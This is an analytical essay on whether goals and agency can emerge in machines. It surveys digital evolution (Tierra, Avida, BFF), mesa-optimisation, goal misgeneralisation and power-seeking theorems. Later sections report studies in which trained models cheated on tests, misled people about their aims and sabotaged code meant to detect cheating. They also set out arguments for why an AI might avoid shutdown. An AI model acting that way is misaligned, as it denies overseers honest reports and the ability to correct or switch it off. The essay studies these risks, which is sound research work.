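- An organism lives in a "large world", where most problems arrive without a clear definition. An algorithm works in a small one, where somebody has already defined the problem.

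Jaeger had developed the last point with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman in a 2022 paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities that things offer to a particular creature. Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. No list of its uses is complete, and we can't deduce the next use from the earlier ones. An organism can find a new use because something is at stake for it. They argue that an algorithm can only recombine possibilities already contained in the inputs and operations its designers chose, so it will never be generally intelligent or an agent in the full sense.

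An experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) complicates this. They used evolutionary computation to connect transistors into a circuit that would oscillate, or produce a regular wave. Instead of oscillating, some of the evolved circuits amplified signals from computers in the laboratory, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The algorithm could only open and close switches, but it had produced a radio receiver, which no one had included among the components.

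Jaeger could fairly reply that the novelty came from the physical circuit, because a simulation would have contained no radio waves unless somebody had included them. The case therefore supports his claim that software alone is confined to a small world. But it counts against any claim that every machine must be confined this way. The same algorithm went beyond the limits its designers had in mind as soon as it had real hardware to work with, although Bird and Layzell still set its goal.

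### High computation and low agency

Two papers from 2026 continue this argument and pay more attention to intermediate cases. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) compares animals and machines by their computing ability, their agency and how much they interact with one another. It defines agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so that it continues to exist as an organised thing. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Present machines score low on agency because people can copy, pause or reset them without loss, and because their failures rarely do them permanent damage.

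They also propose a measure:

J(π) = the expected total of V from now until time T

A = |∂J/∂π|

V is the system's viability, or how far it is from breaking down. The policy π is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its agency, A, is how strongly a change in that rule would affect its future viability.

As a simplified example, let V be 1 while a system survives and 0 afterwards, so that J is its expected lifetime. Suppose a bacterium swims towards food with probability p and has an expected lifetime of 2 + 8p hours. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 48 minutes, and the bacterium's agency is 8. A language model's stored parameters last equally long whatever it answers, so its agency is 0.

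The measure is useful because it makes agency a matter of degree, but somebody still has to choose V. Ashby's homeostat has a good deal of agency if V is the distance of its magnets from their limits, but almost none if V is whether the machine stays in one piece. The formula also measures only how much a system's actions matter to its survival, not whether it acts to survive. A robot vacuum cleaner that always destroyed itself by driving down the stairs might still score quite highly, because its actions determine whether it survives.

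López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, set a stricter standard for agency. Stability isn't enough, they argue, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a steady state. They separate four conditions that people often confuse. An autonomous system regenerates the structures it depends on. A goal-directed system tends to keep itself viable. An agent also anticipates possible futures and changes how it deals with its surroundings in response. An open-ended system can change what counts as viable. A user or designer gives a thermostat its purpose, whereas the parts of an organism have a purpose because they help maintain the whole. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this difference as one sign among several, and do not claim that it separates every organism from every possible machine.

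### Whether a self-maintaining machine would qualify

The usual philosophical objection to all these accounts comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. A functionalist can agree with Jaeger that organisation matters but deny that only living matter can be organised in the right way. If a desire is a state that directs an agent's plans, persists when circumstances change and gives way only to stronger desires, then a machine with such states has desires, whether or not its survival depends on them.

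Someone who ties agency to life can answer that a simulated need puts nothing at risk, just as a simulated stomach digests no food. That answer works against a program that only models an organism, but not against a robot whose program has to keep its own battery charged and joints working, because the battery really can run out.

It also seems wrong to conclude that a system has no goals because it can be copied and paused, though being replaceable may lower the stakes. Bacteria copy themselves constantly, and some form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive. If doctors could restore a person from a backup, she would presumably still want things.

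Whether a machine that had to maintain itself would meet the condition therefore depends on how much of itself it had to maintain:

| System | Must it act to keep going? | Does it make its own parts? | What sets its standard of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | What it needs to survive |
| Homeostat | No | No | Ashby's choice of limits |
| Language model in use | No | No | Its developers and users |
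| Robot that recharges and fits its own spare parts | Yes | No | Partly its designers, partly what it needs to keep running |
| Machine that makes and replaces all its parts | Yes | Yes | Largely what it needs to keep running |

The robot in the fourth row would satisfy Solé and colleagues' definition, at least to some degree. It would not satisfy Jaeger, because a factory would still make its parts. The machine in the last row should satisfy him too, unless he thinks something besides self-manufacture matters. His separation of software from hardware might also matter, but that would need its own argument. Nobody has built such a machine. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a step towards one by suggesting that robots be given soft, easily damaged bodies and sensors to monitor them, so that the robots would have to look after themselves.

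On these accounts, strong agency depends on a kind of organisation that better adaptation doesn't supply. A language model could go on improving at every task people set it and still have no need to keep itself running. Engineers could build a machine with such a need, and its goals might then be its own in the same sense as a bacterium's, but the need would exist because they designed it in. This argument gives little reassurance about the modest reading of the emergence claim, which requires only that we can best predict a system by attributing to it goals that nobody specified. A system could come to meet that condition without having anything at stake.

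## Self-replicating programs that arise from random code

A bacterium maintains and copies itself. No machine yet maintains itself in the way Jaeger requires, but software can easily copy itself. A program of a few instructions can write a duplicate of itself into a computer's memory, and if the duplicates vary and compete for space, natural selection begins without anyone writing a fitness function. In nearly every system described so far, a person decided what counted as success. Self-copying programs rely least on such a decision, so they are the most direct test of whether a goal can arise without anyone supplying it.

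### Tierra's parasites

An early experiment of this kind was Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with one program he had written by hand. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes this ancestor, which had 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same length, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and most error-prone. Meanwhile, random errors flipped bits in the programs.

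The best-known result in Tierra is a parasite that can arise from one flipped bit. The ancestor marks places in its code with short patterns, such as 1100 for its copying routine and 1110 for its end. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the program treats the start of the copying routine as its end and measures its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring then has only 45 instructions and no copying routine. It can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so it can use the copying routine of an 80-instruction neighbour. Ray found that the parasite competed better than its host.

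Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted these parasites, and new parasites evolved that overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared later, which took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Ray designed none of this into the ancestor, which he wrote to help debug the simulator. But he did design the programming language so that mutated programs would often still work, and he chose which programs the reaper would delete first.

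### Avida and the need for intermediate rewards

Avida, the system in which Charles Ofria's organisms evolved to evade his test for fast copying, can reward programs for doing calculations, which Tierra did not. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to investigate how evolution could produce an ability that requires many parts to work together.

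Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could copy itself and do nothing else. A program that performed any of nine logic functions on the numbers it received got extra processor time. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The simplest functions doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million times as much processor time as an equally long one that performed none.

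| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more different programs on average than those in the first row. No particular simpler function was necessary, but the organisms needed some simpler functions to build on. This agrees with Ashby's arithmetic, in which a system that cannot keep partial successes may take almost forever to succeed.

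Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. A mutation in its parent had cut the parent's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the offspring, the offspring could no longer perform EQU, so a mutation that was harmful when it arose had helped make EQU possible.

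The organisms evolved their own ways of computing EQU, which differed from one population to another. But the ability was useful to them only because the researchers had chosen to reward comparing strings with processor time. By their analysis, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both start with a replicator that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, removed that as well. Their best-known experiments use BFF, an extension of a deliberately tiny programming language called Brainfuck. Each program is a tape of 64 bytes. A byte can take 256 values, of which ten are instructions and the rest mostly do nothing. The program and its data share the same tape, so a program can rewrite itself as it runs. The procedure is:

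1. Fill the "soup" with 131,072 tapes of random bytes.
2. Pick two tapes at random and join them into one tape of 128 bytes.
3. Run the joined tape as a single program until it ends or reaches a limit of 8,192 steps.
4. Cut it in half again and return both halves to the soup, with whatever changes the run has made.
5. Repeat, in most versions with a low rate of random mutation.

No step scores the programs or rewards copying. At first most runs do little, because most bytes are not instructions. Then, in some soups, a program appears that copies itself over its partner's tape. Both tapes go back into the soup, where each can overwrite another. If every copy succeeded, 17 doublings would fill the soup.

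One replicator that appeared has the instructions `[[{.>]-]` near the start of its tape and their mirror image near the end. The loop `{.>` copies the program one byte at a time. The `{` moves a write head one place to the left, the `.` copies the byte under a read head to the place under the write head, and the `>` moves the read head one place to the right. A closing bracket then repeats the loop. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined tape, so the write head's first move left wraps it round to the far end. The first byte therefore goes to the last place, the second to the second-to-last, and so on, which writes the program into the partner backwards. The reversed copy still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

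Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by measuring how far they could compress the soup, since thousands of copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds in which programs pair up across the soup. They took over about as often with mutation switched off. Only 3 of 1,000 runs lasting 128 epochs had a takeover, whereas a hand-written replicator added to a fresh soup took over in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starting programs or random mutations.

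Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none ever appeared. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but billions of runs still produced no replicators.

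### The 2026 re-examination

The compression measure detects a replicator only after it has spread, so it can't distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its later success. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests single programs. It runs a program beside a tape of random noise, takes whatever the program wrote there, runs that beside fresh noise, and repeats this for five generations along several separate lines. If at least 48 of the 64 bytes are reliably preserved, the program counts as a replicator.

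Two of this team's five members, Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on the 2024 paper. The team thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for pointing out that random search found replicators quickly. They then counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, before the first replicator appeared.

| Source of new programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
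| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Pairs of programs run together, as in 2024 | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because two heads that start 64 places apart point to the same place in each tape, so the program has no need to line them up before copying. With that mix, random sampling found a replicator after testing about one fifty-third as many programs as the interacting soup. (Knierim and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 25, apparently because they divided the number of pairings, each of which tests two programs.)

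They also tried mutating programs gradually, because drawing a whole new program each time changes far more bytes than an interaction does. When each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing, the best mix still needed only 1.9 million programs. With uniformly random changes, the same process needed 950 million, 190 times as many as interaction.

So interaction helps a soup that starts with no useful bias, and the 2024 paper was right that blind mutation was a poor explanation of what happened there. But choosing a suitable mix of bytes helps much more. A standard soup filled with the best mix would contain 1.4 replicators on average before any program had run. People chose that mix because they knew how the language works, so it is another case of built-in structure. The 2026 results therefore undermine the idea that interaction is an unusually powerful way to discover replicators, but they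 don't show that unaided chance would do better.

A second set of experiments tested whether replicators have to be built from smaller pieces. Knierim and colleagues define a merger as the copying of adjacent bytes that no program had copied together before. They cancelled any interaction that would produce a merger above a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but no longer took over the soup. Even when the researchers forbade all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40 per cent of very long runs produced a replicator.

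Replicators still needed interaction to spread, because a replicator spreads by overwriting another program, and programs that change independently never overwrite each other. Once copies compete for tapes, the soup has variation, selection and inheritance, so the takeover is ordinary natural selection. It begins after the first replicator has arisen by other means.

### From replicators to a theory of intelligence

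Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) connects experiments like these to a general account of life and mind. According to MindBlog (2026), the book defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". This definition resembles Lawrence Fogel's from the 1960s, which combined prediction with a suitable response, but it is far broader.

The argument starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea, around 1950, that anything able to reproduce itself must contain a kind of computer. Agüera y Arcas means "computer" literally, and told the Harvard Gazette in *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) that brains are literally computers. The next step, as summarised in a second post on MindBlog, is that replicators tend to arise wherever physics allows computation and there is free energy and randomness, because things that copy themselves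 last longer than things that don't.

Replicators then combine into larger ones, which biologists call symbiogenesis. The standard example is the merger of two single-celled organisms that gave our cells their mitochondria. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, partners in such a relationship must model each other. In *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), Agüera y Arcas reasoned that anything that copies itself in changing surroundings, among other living things, will need to respond and predict. He added that he was not sure life and intelligence were different. According to a reader's summary, Lessonist's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a bacterium has the goal of staying alive once its model of the world includes itself and guides its actions.

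The random-code experiments support the claim that replicators can arise without anyone designing them. They give much weaker support to the claim that replicators should be expected almost anywhere. No replicators arose in the random SUBLEQ soups, even though SUBLEQ allows computation. Replicators seem to arise only where short ones are possible, and chemists would have to determine whether early chemistry was more like BFF or SUBLEQ.

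The claim about mergers has less support now. An abstract for one of his lectures, in Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (2025), states that digital life evolves through symbiogenesis, not through the random mutation and selection that Darwinian theory usually presumes. A reviewer in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) suggested that natural selection might lose its primacy as an explanation of evolution. But replicators appeared in BFF when mergers were blocked, and they then competed. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer regard the pairing of programs in BFF as a good model of it.

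These experiments provide no evidence for the later steps, from copying to prediction and from prediction to a goal. A BFF replicator overwrites its partner in the same way whatever the partner contains, so a model of the partner would not help it copy itself. Tierra's parasites depend on their neighbours, but they only search memory for a pattern. The later steps may well hold for animals, since a creature that anticipates a predator plausibly leaves more offspring. The programs in these soups could replicate without anticipating anything.

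### Whether a replicator is an agent

The population in the soup adapted without anyone supplying a score as a goal, and it developed a tendency to copy that no one had written into the starting tapes. This is the clearest case so far of spontaneous emergence, though the researchers chose a language with copying instructions and fixed the number of tapes that programs competed for.

On Sutton's account, the replicator has a goal if we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. One run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues followed closely gives reason to doubt that it does. The first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355, but a zero in its code would end its copying loop. After a period that the researchers call "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over. The first replicator had run the same loop and failed, whereas someone who thought it was trying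 to spread would have expected it to find a way round the zeros. Attributing a goal may help to predict the soup over thousands of epochs, but for any single program the loop is a simpler and more accurate guide.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) give a stricter answer in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. The three dogmas are habits of reinforcement learning that David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan criticised in a 2024 paper: describing the environment in detail but not the agent, treating learning as a search for a final solution, and reducing every goal to a single reward number. Hamidi and Deacon think evolution can help correct the second and third, but they deny that it can explain what an agent is.

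Their argument traces where an agent's standards come from. A program that learns by reinforcement gets its reward from an engineer, so its standards come from the engineer. A reward for curiosity doesn't change this, because an engineer also defined curiosity. An animal's rewards come from bodily needs, such as keeping its temperature within limits, and evolution set those limits. But evolution works only on things that already survive and reproduce, so it can't explain how the first such things arose. Evolution also has no goals of its own to pass on.

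Hamidi and Deacon look for the end of the chain in thermodynamics. A candle flame keeps its shape for a while, but it burns the wax that sustains it as fast as it can. An agent has to limit such processes so that they preserve it. Their model is a simple hypothetical virus called an autogen, in which a set of molecules speed up each other's production and some of the products assemble into a shell. Either process would run down alone, but the shell stops the molecules from drifting apart, and the molecules supply material to repair the shell. Hamidi and Deacon regard the autogen as a minimal agent because it can succeed or fail at persisting and it produces the conditions for its own success.

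A BFF replicator falls short of that standard. It persists by copying itself, which is part of what Hamidi and Deacon require. But Google's computer reads the instructions, supplies the energy and keeps every tape intact between runs, and the replicator does nothing to maintain any of this. Hamidi and Deacon similarly argue that genes carry information only if a system able to read them already exists.

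One could object that real viruses also depend on machinery they don't make, which seems true and is one reason biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. The autogen is also limited as evidence, because it is a theoretical model and Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that such minimal agency would be necessary but far from sufficient for human agency. Still, they are right that selection among copies doesn't explain the thing that gets copied. If replication alone made something an agent, the single self-copying byte in Forth would be an agent, and the word would mean very little.

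### Why digital evolution has stopped short

More than three decades after Tierra, no population of self-copying programs has produced anything close to general intelligence. Ray hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of most major animal groups more than 500 million years ago, but conceded that his first results fell far short.

One likely reason these programs don't develop further is that they only need to copy themselves to persist. A few instructions are enough to copy a tape, and extra abilities mostly use up time and space. In a version of the 2024 experiment with one long shared tape, the shortest replicators tended to be the most stable. Avida's organisms went further because the researchers rewarded a series of steps towards EQU. Without the intermediate rewards, EQU didn't evolve. A designer who wanted general intelligence this way would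 need either to know all the intermediate steps or to build a world that keeps generating new ones. Available computing power is also a limit.

Researchers on open-ended evolution attempt the second. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) describes open-endedness as a system's capacity to keep producing novel and meaningful structure without a fixed objective. Hamidi and Deacon review several ways to pursue open-endedness.

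Novelty search replaces the objective with a reward for behaving differently from earlier candidates. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in 2011 on simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends lay close to the exit. When they selected robots for getting near the exit, the robots got stuck in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. The success rate rose to 39 of 40 when they selected robots for reaching places no earlier robot had reached. A person still has to decide which differences to reward, since most ways of being different are useless.

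A minimal criterion replaces ranking with a threshold, and anything that passes it may reproduce. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley combined this threshold with coevolution by evolving mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes grew more complex even though nobody had set complexity as a target. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues built a similar system, called POET, with two-legged walkers and obstacle courses. They found that walkers could master some courses only after practising on others.

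A third proposal is to encourage niches, so that creatures can escape competition by living differently instead of all converging on one best design. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine serves a related purpose by keeping weaker agents whose descendants may perform well.

Researchers have few practical measures of open-endedness, so it is hard to tell how well any of this works. Jain and colleagues developed several for a grid of up to 40,000 cells, each controlled by its own small neural network. They built in the rule that a cell survives by copying a living neighbour's network with mutations. In 20 of 24 long runs, the population sustained itself for 1,000 generations. But settings that increased the variety of visible cell states reduced the variety of networks, and vice versa. One measure from earlier research stayed near its maximum even when a single type dominated the grid.

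Even a perfect measure of variety would not measure intelligence, because a grid could produce new patterns forever without any of them getting better at handling unfamiliar problems. Brant and Stanley's robots faced a growing range of mazes, but no other kind of problem.

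## Human evolution as a precedent for machine agency

Digital evolution has come nowhere near general intelligence, but biological evolution produced it at least once, in human beings. It also produced goals, since people want things that nobody programmed them to want. Researchers who expect agency to emerge in machines often cite this history as a precedent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

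1. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants.
2. Selection produced brains that pursue goals such as food, sex and company.
3. Those goals led to descendants in the surroundings where they evolved, but they are not the same as having descendants. People who use contraception still want sex.
4. Training a neural network also favours whatever scores well by some measure.
5. Training may therefore produce a system with a goal that led to high scores during training but leads somewhere else afterwards.

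Few people dispute the first three steps. The fourth is a comparison of two processes that work quite differently. The fifth is only a claim about what may happen, and one precedent isn't enough to show how likely that outcome is.

### Optimisers that produce optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most careful version of the argument. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly by a standard represented inside the system. By this definition, the person who searched through possible designs for a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, even though it keeps water in the bottle. Most image classifiers are like the cap, because training optimises them but they don't do any searching themselves.

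Training might, however, find a network that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. Engineers write the standard that the base optimiser applies, but not the mesa-optimiser's, which is whichever one happened to produce good scores. In their analogy, evolution is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers.

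Their simplest example is a program that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so a program that looks for red things earns just as much as one that looks for doors. The two behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. If the program then heads skilfully for the red objects, it has kept its ability but is pursuing the wrong goal.

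A network could also score well with a large stock of ready-made responses and no search at all. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to win when the surroundings are varied. Suppose there are N situations, each needing different behaviour, and training has a total amount P of optimising effort to spend. Building an internal search of strength x costs f(x), and whatever is left goes into ready-made responses, spread evenly over the situations. Each situation then gets

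(P − f(x))/N + x

The search counts in full every time because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation it faces. Suppose P is 100 and f(x) = x². With one situation, the best value of x is 0.5, and nearly all the effort goes into ready-made responses. With ten situations, the best value is 5, which gives each situation 12.5 units instead of the 10 it would get without search. With twenty, the search takes the whole budget. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it suggests why plants can manage with fixed responses while an animal that meets many situations benefits from a brain.

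They also note that evolution, unlike training, has to work through what Zador called the genomic bottleneck, which favours compact general procedures such as search. Training sets each parameter of a network directly, so it lacks this particular pressure. They call the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

There is now better evidence that search can arise without anyone designing it. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned by reinforcement to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Unlike AlphaZero, whose designers gave it a tree search, this network had no built-in planner. The researchers could still read from its internal activity where it was going to push each box, several moves ahead. When they altered that activity, the network followed the altered plan. This looks very much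 like a mesa-optimiser, but the plans were for solving the puzzle, which is what the reward encouraged, so a system can learn to plan without also acquiring an unintended goal.

### Whether training resembles evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution as a precedent in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, they note that our ancestors evolved to like sweet food, which supplied energy, and that their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. They say that an observer of early humans could hardly have predicted this. They conclude that a very capable AI would almost certainly end up with strange goals that its developers had not chosen.

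The example shows that one training history is compatible with many goals, but not that the choice among them is close to random. Training might favour some goals over others, and engineers can test a system, change its training and try again, which evolution could not do deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a weak system may not reveal what a much stronger one would do. That worry is reasonable, but we can't judge how serious it is from the history of sweeteners.

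Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the comparison fails at a more basic level. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of its training, as human civilisation leapt ahead of genetic evolution. An animal's brain adjusts itself an enormous number of times during its life, but almost none of this learning passes into its genes, so the next generation has to start again. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because they began teaching one another, which let knowledge accumulate. A neural network has no comparable loss during training, because each adjustment stays in its parameters, so an AI could not make a similar leap by starting to keep what it had been losing.

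In other writing from the same year, Pope argued that training resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Evolution set up the brain's reward system and some of its wiring, and each person's values form through experience. Training adjusts a network's parameters directly, much as experience adjusts the connections in a brain. On this comparison, the better precedent for a trained network is a child raised with praise and punishment.

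Some of Pope's history is too simple. Young songbirds and chimpanzees also learn from their elders, so the loss of learned knowledge between generations was never complete. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also disputes his conclusion, arguing that explaining one development in human history would not make evolution worthless as evidence about everything else. If we applied that standard generally, we would have to give up most arguments from past cases.

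Pope is convincing about the mechanism, and his explanation of the human leap greatly weakens the case for expecting the same leap in AI. But his argument is about speed, and it leaves open what goals an AI would develop. Upbringing is not a reassuring precedent for goals either. A child who gets praise for good marks may come to love the subject, the marks or the praise, and her parents can't tell which until the three conflict. Evolution, upbringing and training all favour certain results without specifying what inside the learner should produce them.

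### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments can test this without any analogy. In the best-known one, reported in 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple computer game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

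The coin had always been in the same place during training, so the agents got the same reward whether they were pursuing the coin or heading for that place. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents made the mistake much less often, so the cause was a gap in the training rather than a general difficulty in learning about coins.

In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. NARS might in principle keep a goal after it no longer serves its original purpose. Something similar happened in this game, though the network had no explicit goals.

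Nobody showed that the CoinRun agent represented the end of the level as a goal and searched for ways to reach it. A large collection of habits for moving right would produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the goal a system appears to pursue from the standard it uses internally, and CoinRun gives direct evidence only about the first. That evidence is enough to support the modest reading of the emergence claim, at least in a small way, because someone who thought the agent wanted to reach the right-hand wall would predict its behaviour much better than someone who knew only the reward.

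OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which Bowen Baker and colleagues described in 2019, learned surprising behaviour that served the intended goal. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for using the boxes and ramps in their simulated world. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away before the seekers could move. Eventually some seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, which the designers had not known was possible.

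The tools were new, but the points for hiding and seeking explain all of this behavior. The agents took ramps because it helped them win, though a person who watched only the videos might think they had acquired a desire to own ramps.

More recent experiments with language models are harder to explain as habits in a toy world. In a study released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave people, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class.

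Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with reinforcement learning in November 2025. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it began to mislead people about its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour went away.

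In both experiments, training a narrow behaviour produced a broad trait. The control conditions suggest that the models had learned something about what kind of assistant would act that way, since training on the same code or the same cheating had less effect on their broader behaviour when it had an innocent explanation. These results support the fifth step of the argument better than CoinRun does. But a tendency to give hostile answers is not yet a goal that a system pursues across situations, and the models had presumably learned what a hostile assistant is like from human writing.

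### Intelligence without a wish to survive

Many fears about AI concern the goal of self-preservation. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence does not produce this goal. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which leaves open what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they argue, but AI systems did not evolve that way and so have no such instinct unless somebody builds it in.

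The optimists described in *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, add that even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. They think the analogy with humans breaks down at this point. Orangutans are very intelligent, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. These examples are decent evidence about dominance but weaker evidence about survival, because orangutans and elephants of both sexes try to stay alive. The optimists' argument would weaken if copies of AI systems began to compete for survival outside human control.

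In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro had already given a different reason to expect self-preservation. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has no fear of death, but if it can work out that it will play no more chess once switched off, it has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro argued that almost any goal would also give a system reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and protect the goal from change. Philosophers call such aims instrumental because they are means to something else, and they call the claim that very different goals lead to the same means instrumental convergence.

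Omohundro never assumed an instinct, so LeCun and Zador's argument about instinct doesn't answer him. In an online debate about their article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell repeated his remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control.

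LeCun's answer works best for short tasks. A system that expects to finish in two minutes gains little by resisting being switched off, whereas one that manages a factory for years would lose much more of what it is working towards. His answer also assumes that the system has the goal its designers intended, which the CoinRun agents did not. Omohundro's robot, besides having a goal, must care about the future, understand that being switched off would interfere with that goal, have some way to prevent it, and have no stronger reason to allow it. A particular system may lack any of these abilities or preferences.

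Language models add a possibility missing from both arguments. They learn from text written by people who wanted to live, so a model could express a wish to survive just by imitating them, without having a survival instinct or working out that survival would serve some other goal.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of Omohundro's argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems concern an idealised agent in a world with finitely many states. The agent always knows which state it is in and what each action will do. Each state gives a fixed reward, and the agent collects as much reward as possible.

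A hypothetical robot has three possible states: in the workshop, in the garden, or off. It starts in the workshop, can stay where it is or move between the workshop and the garden, and can switch itself off, which is permanent. If each state gives a different reward and the robot cares almost entirely about the long run, it will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there.

Three different rewards can come in six possible orders. Off has the highest reward in two of them, so the robot switches itself off. In the other four, it stays on. Staying on is the better plan more often because it leaves two places to go instead of one, not because the rewards favour survival as such. If the robot could move freely among 99 rooms, off would be best in one case in a hundred.

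Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how much reward the agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect a long-run reward of 3/4 per step from either room, the average of the highest of three such numbers. From the off state it can expect only 1/2. So the rooms have more power than the off state, and keeping that power is optimal for most reward functions.

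The general theorem applies to any reward function and covers every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If one choice leaves open a copy of everything the other offers, and more, then the first choice is better under at least as many of these reassignments as the second. An agent that cares about the long run will therefore often do best to avoid states it can't leave, including being switched off.

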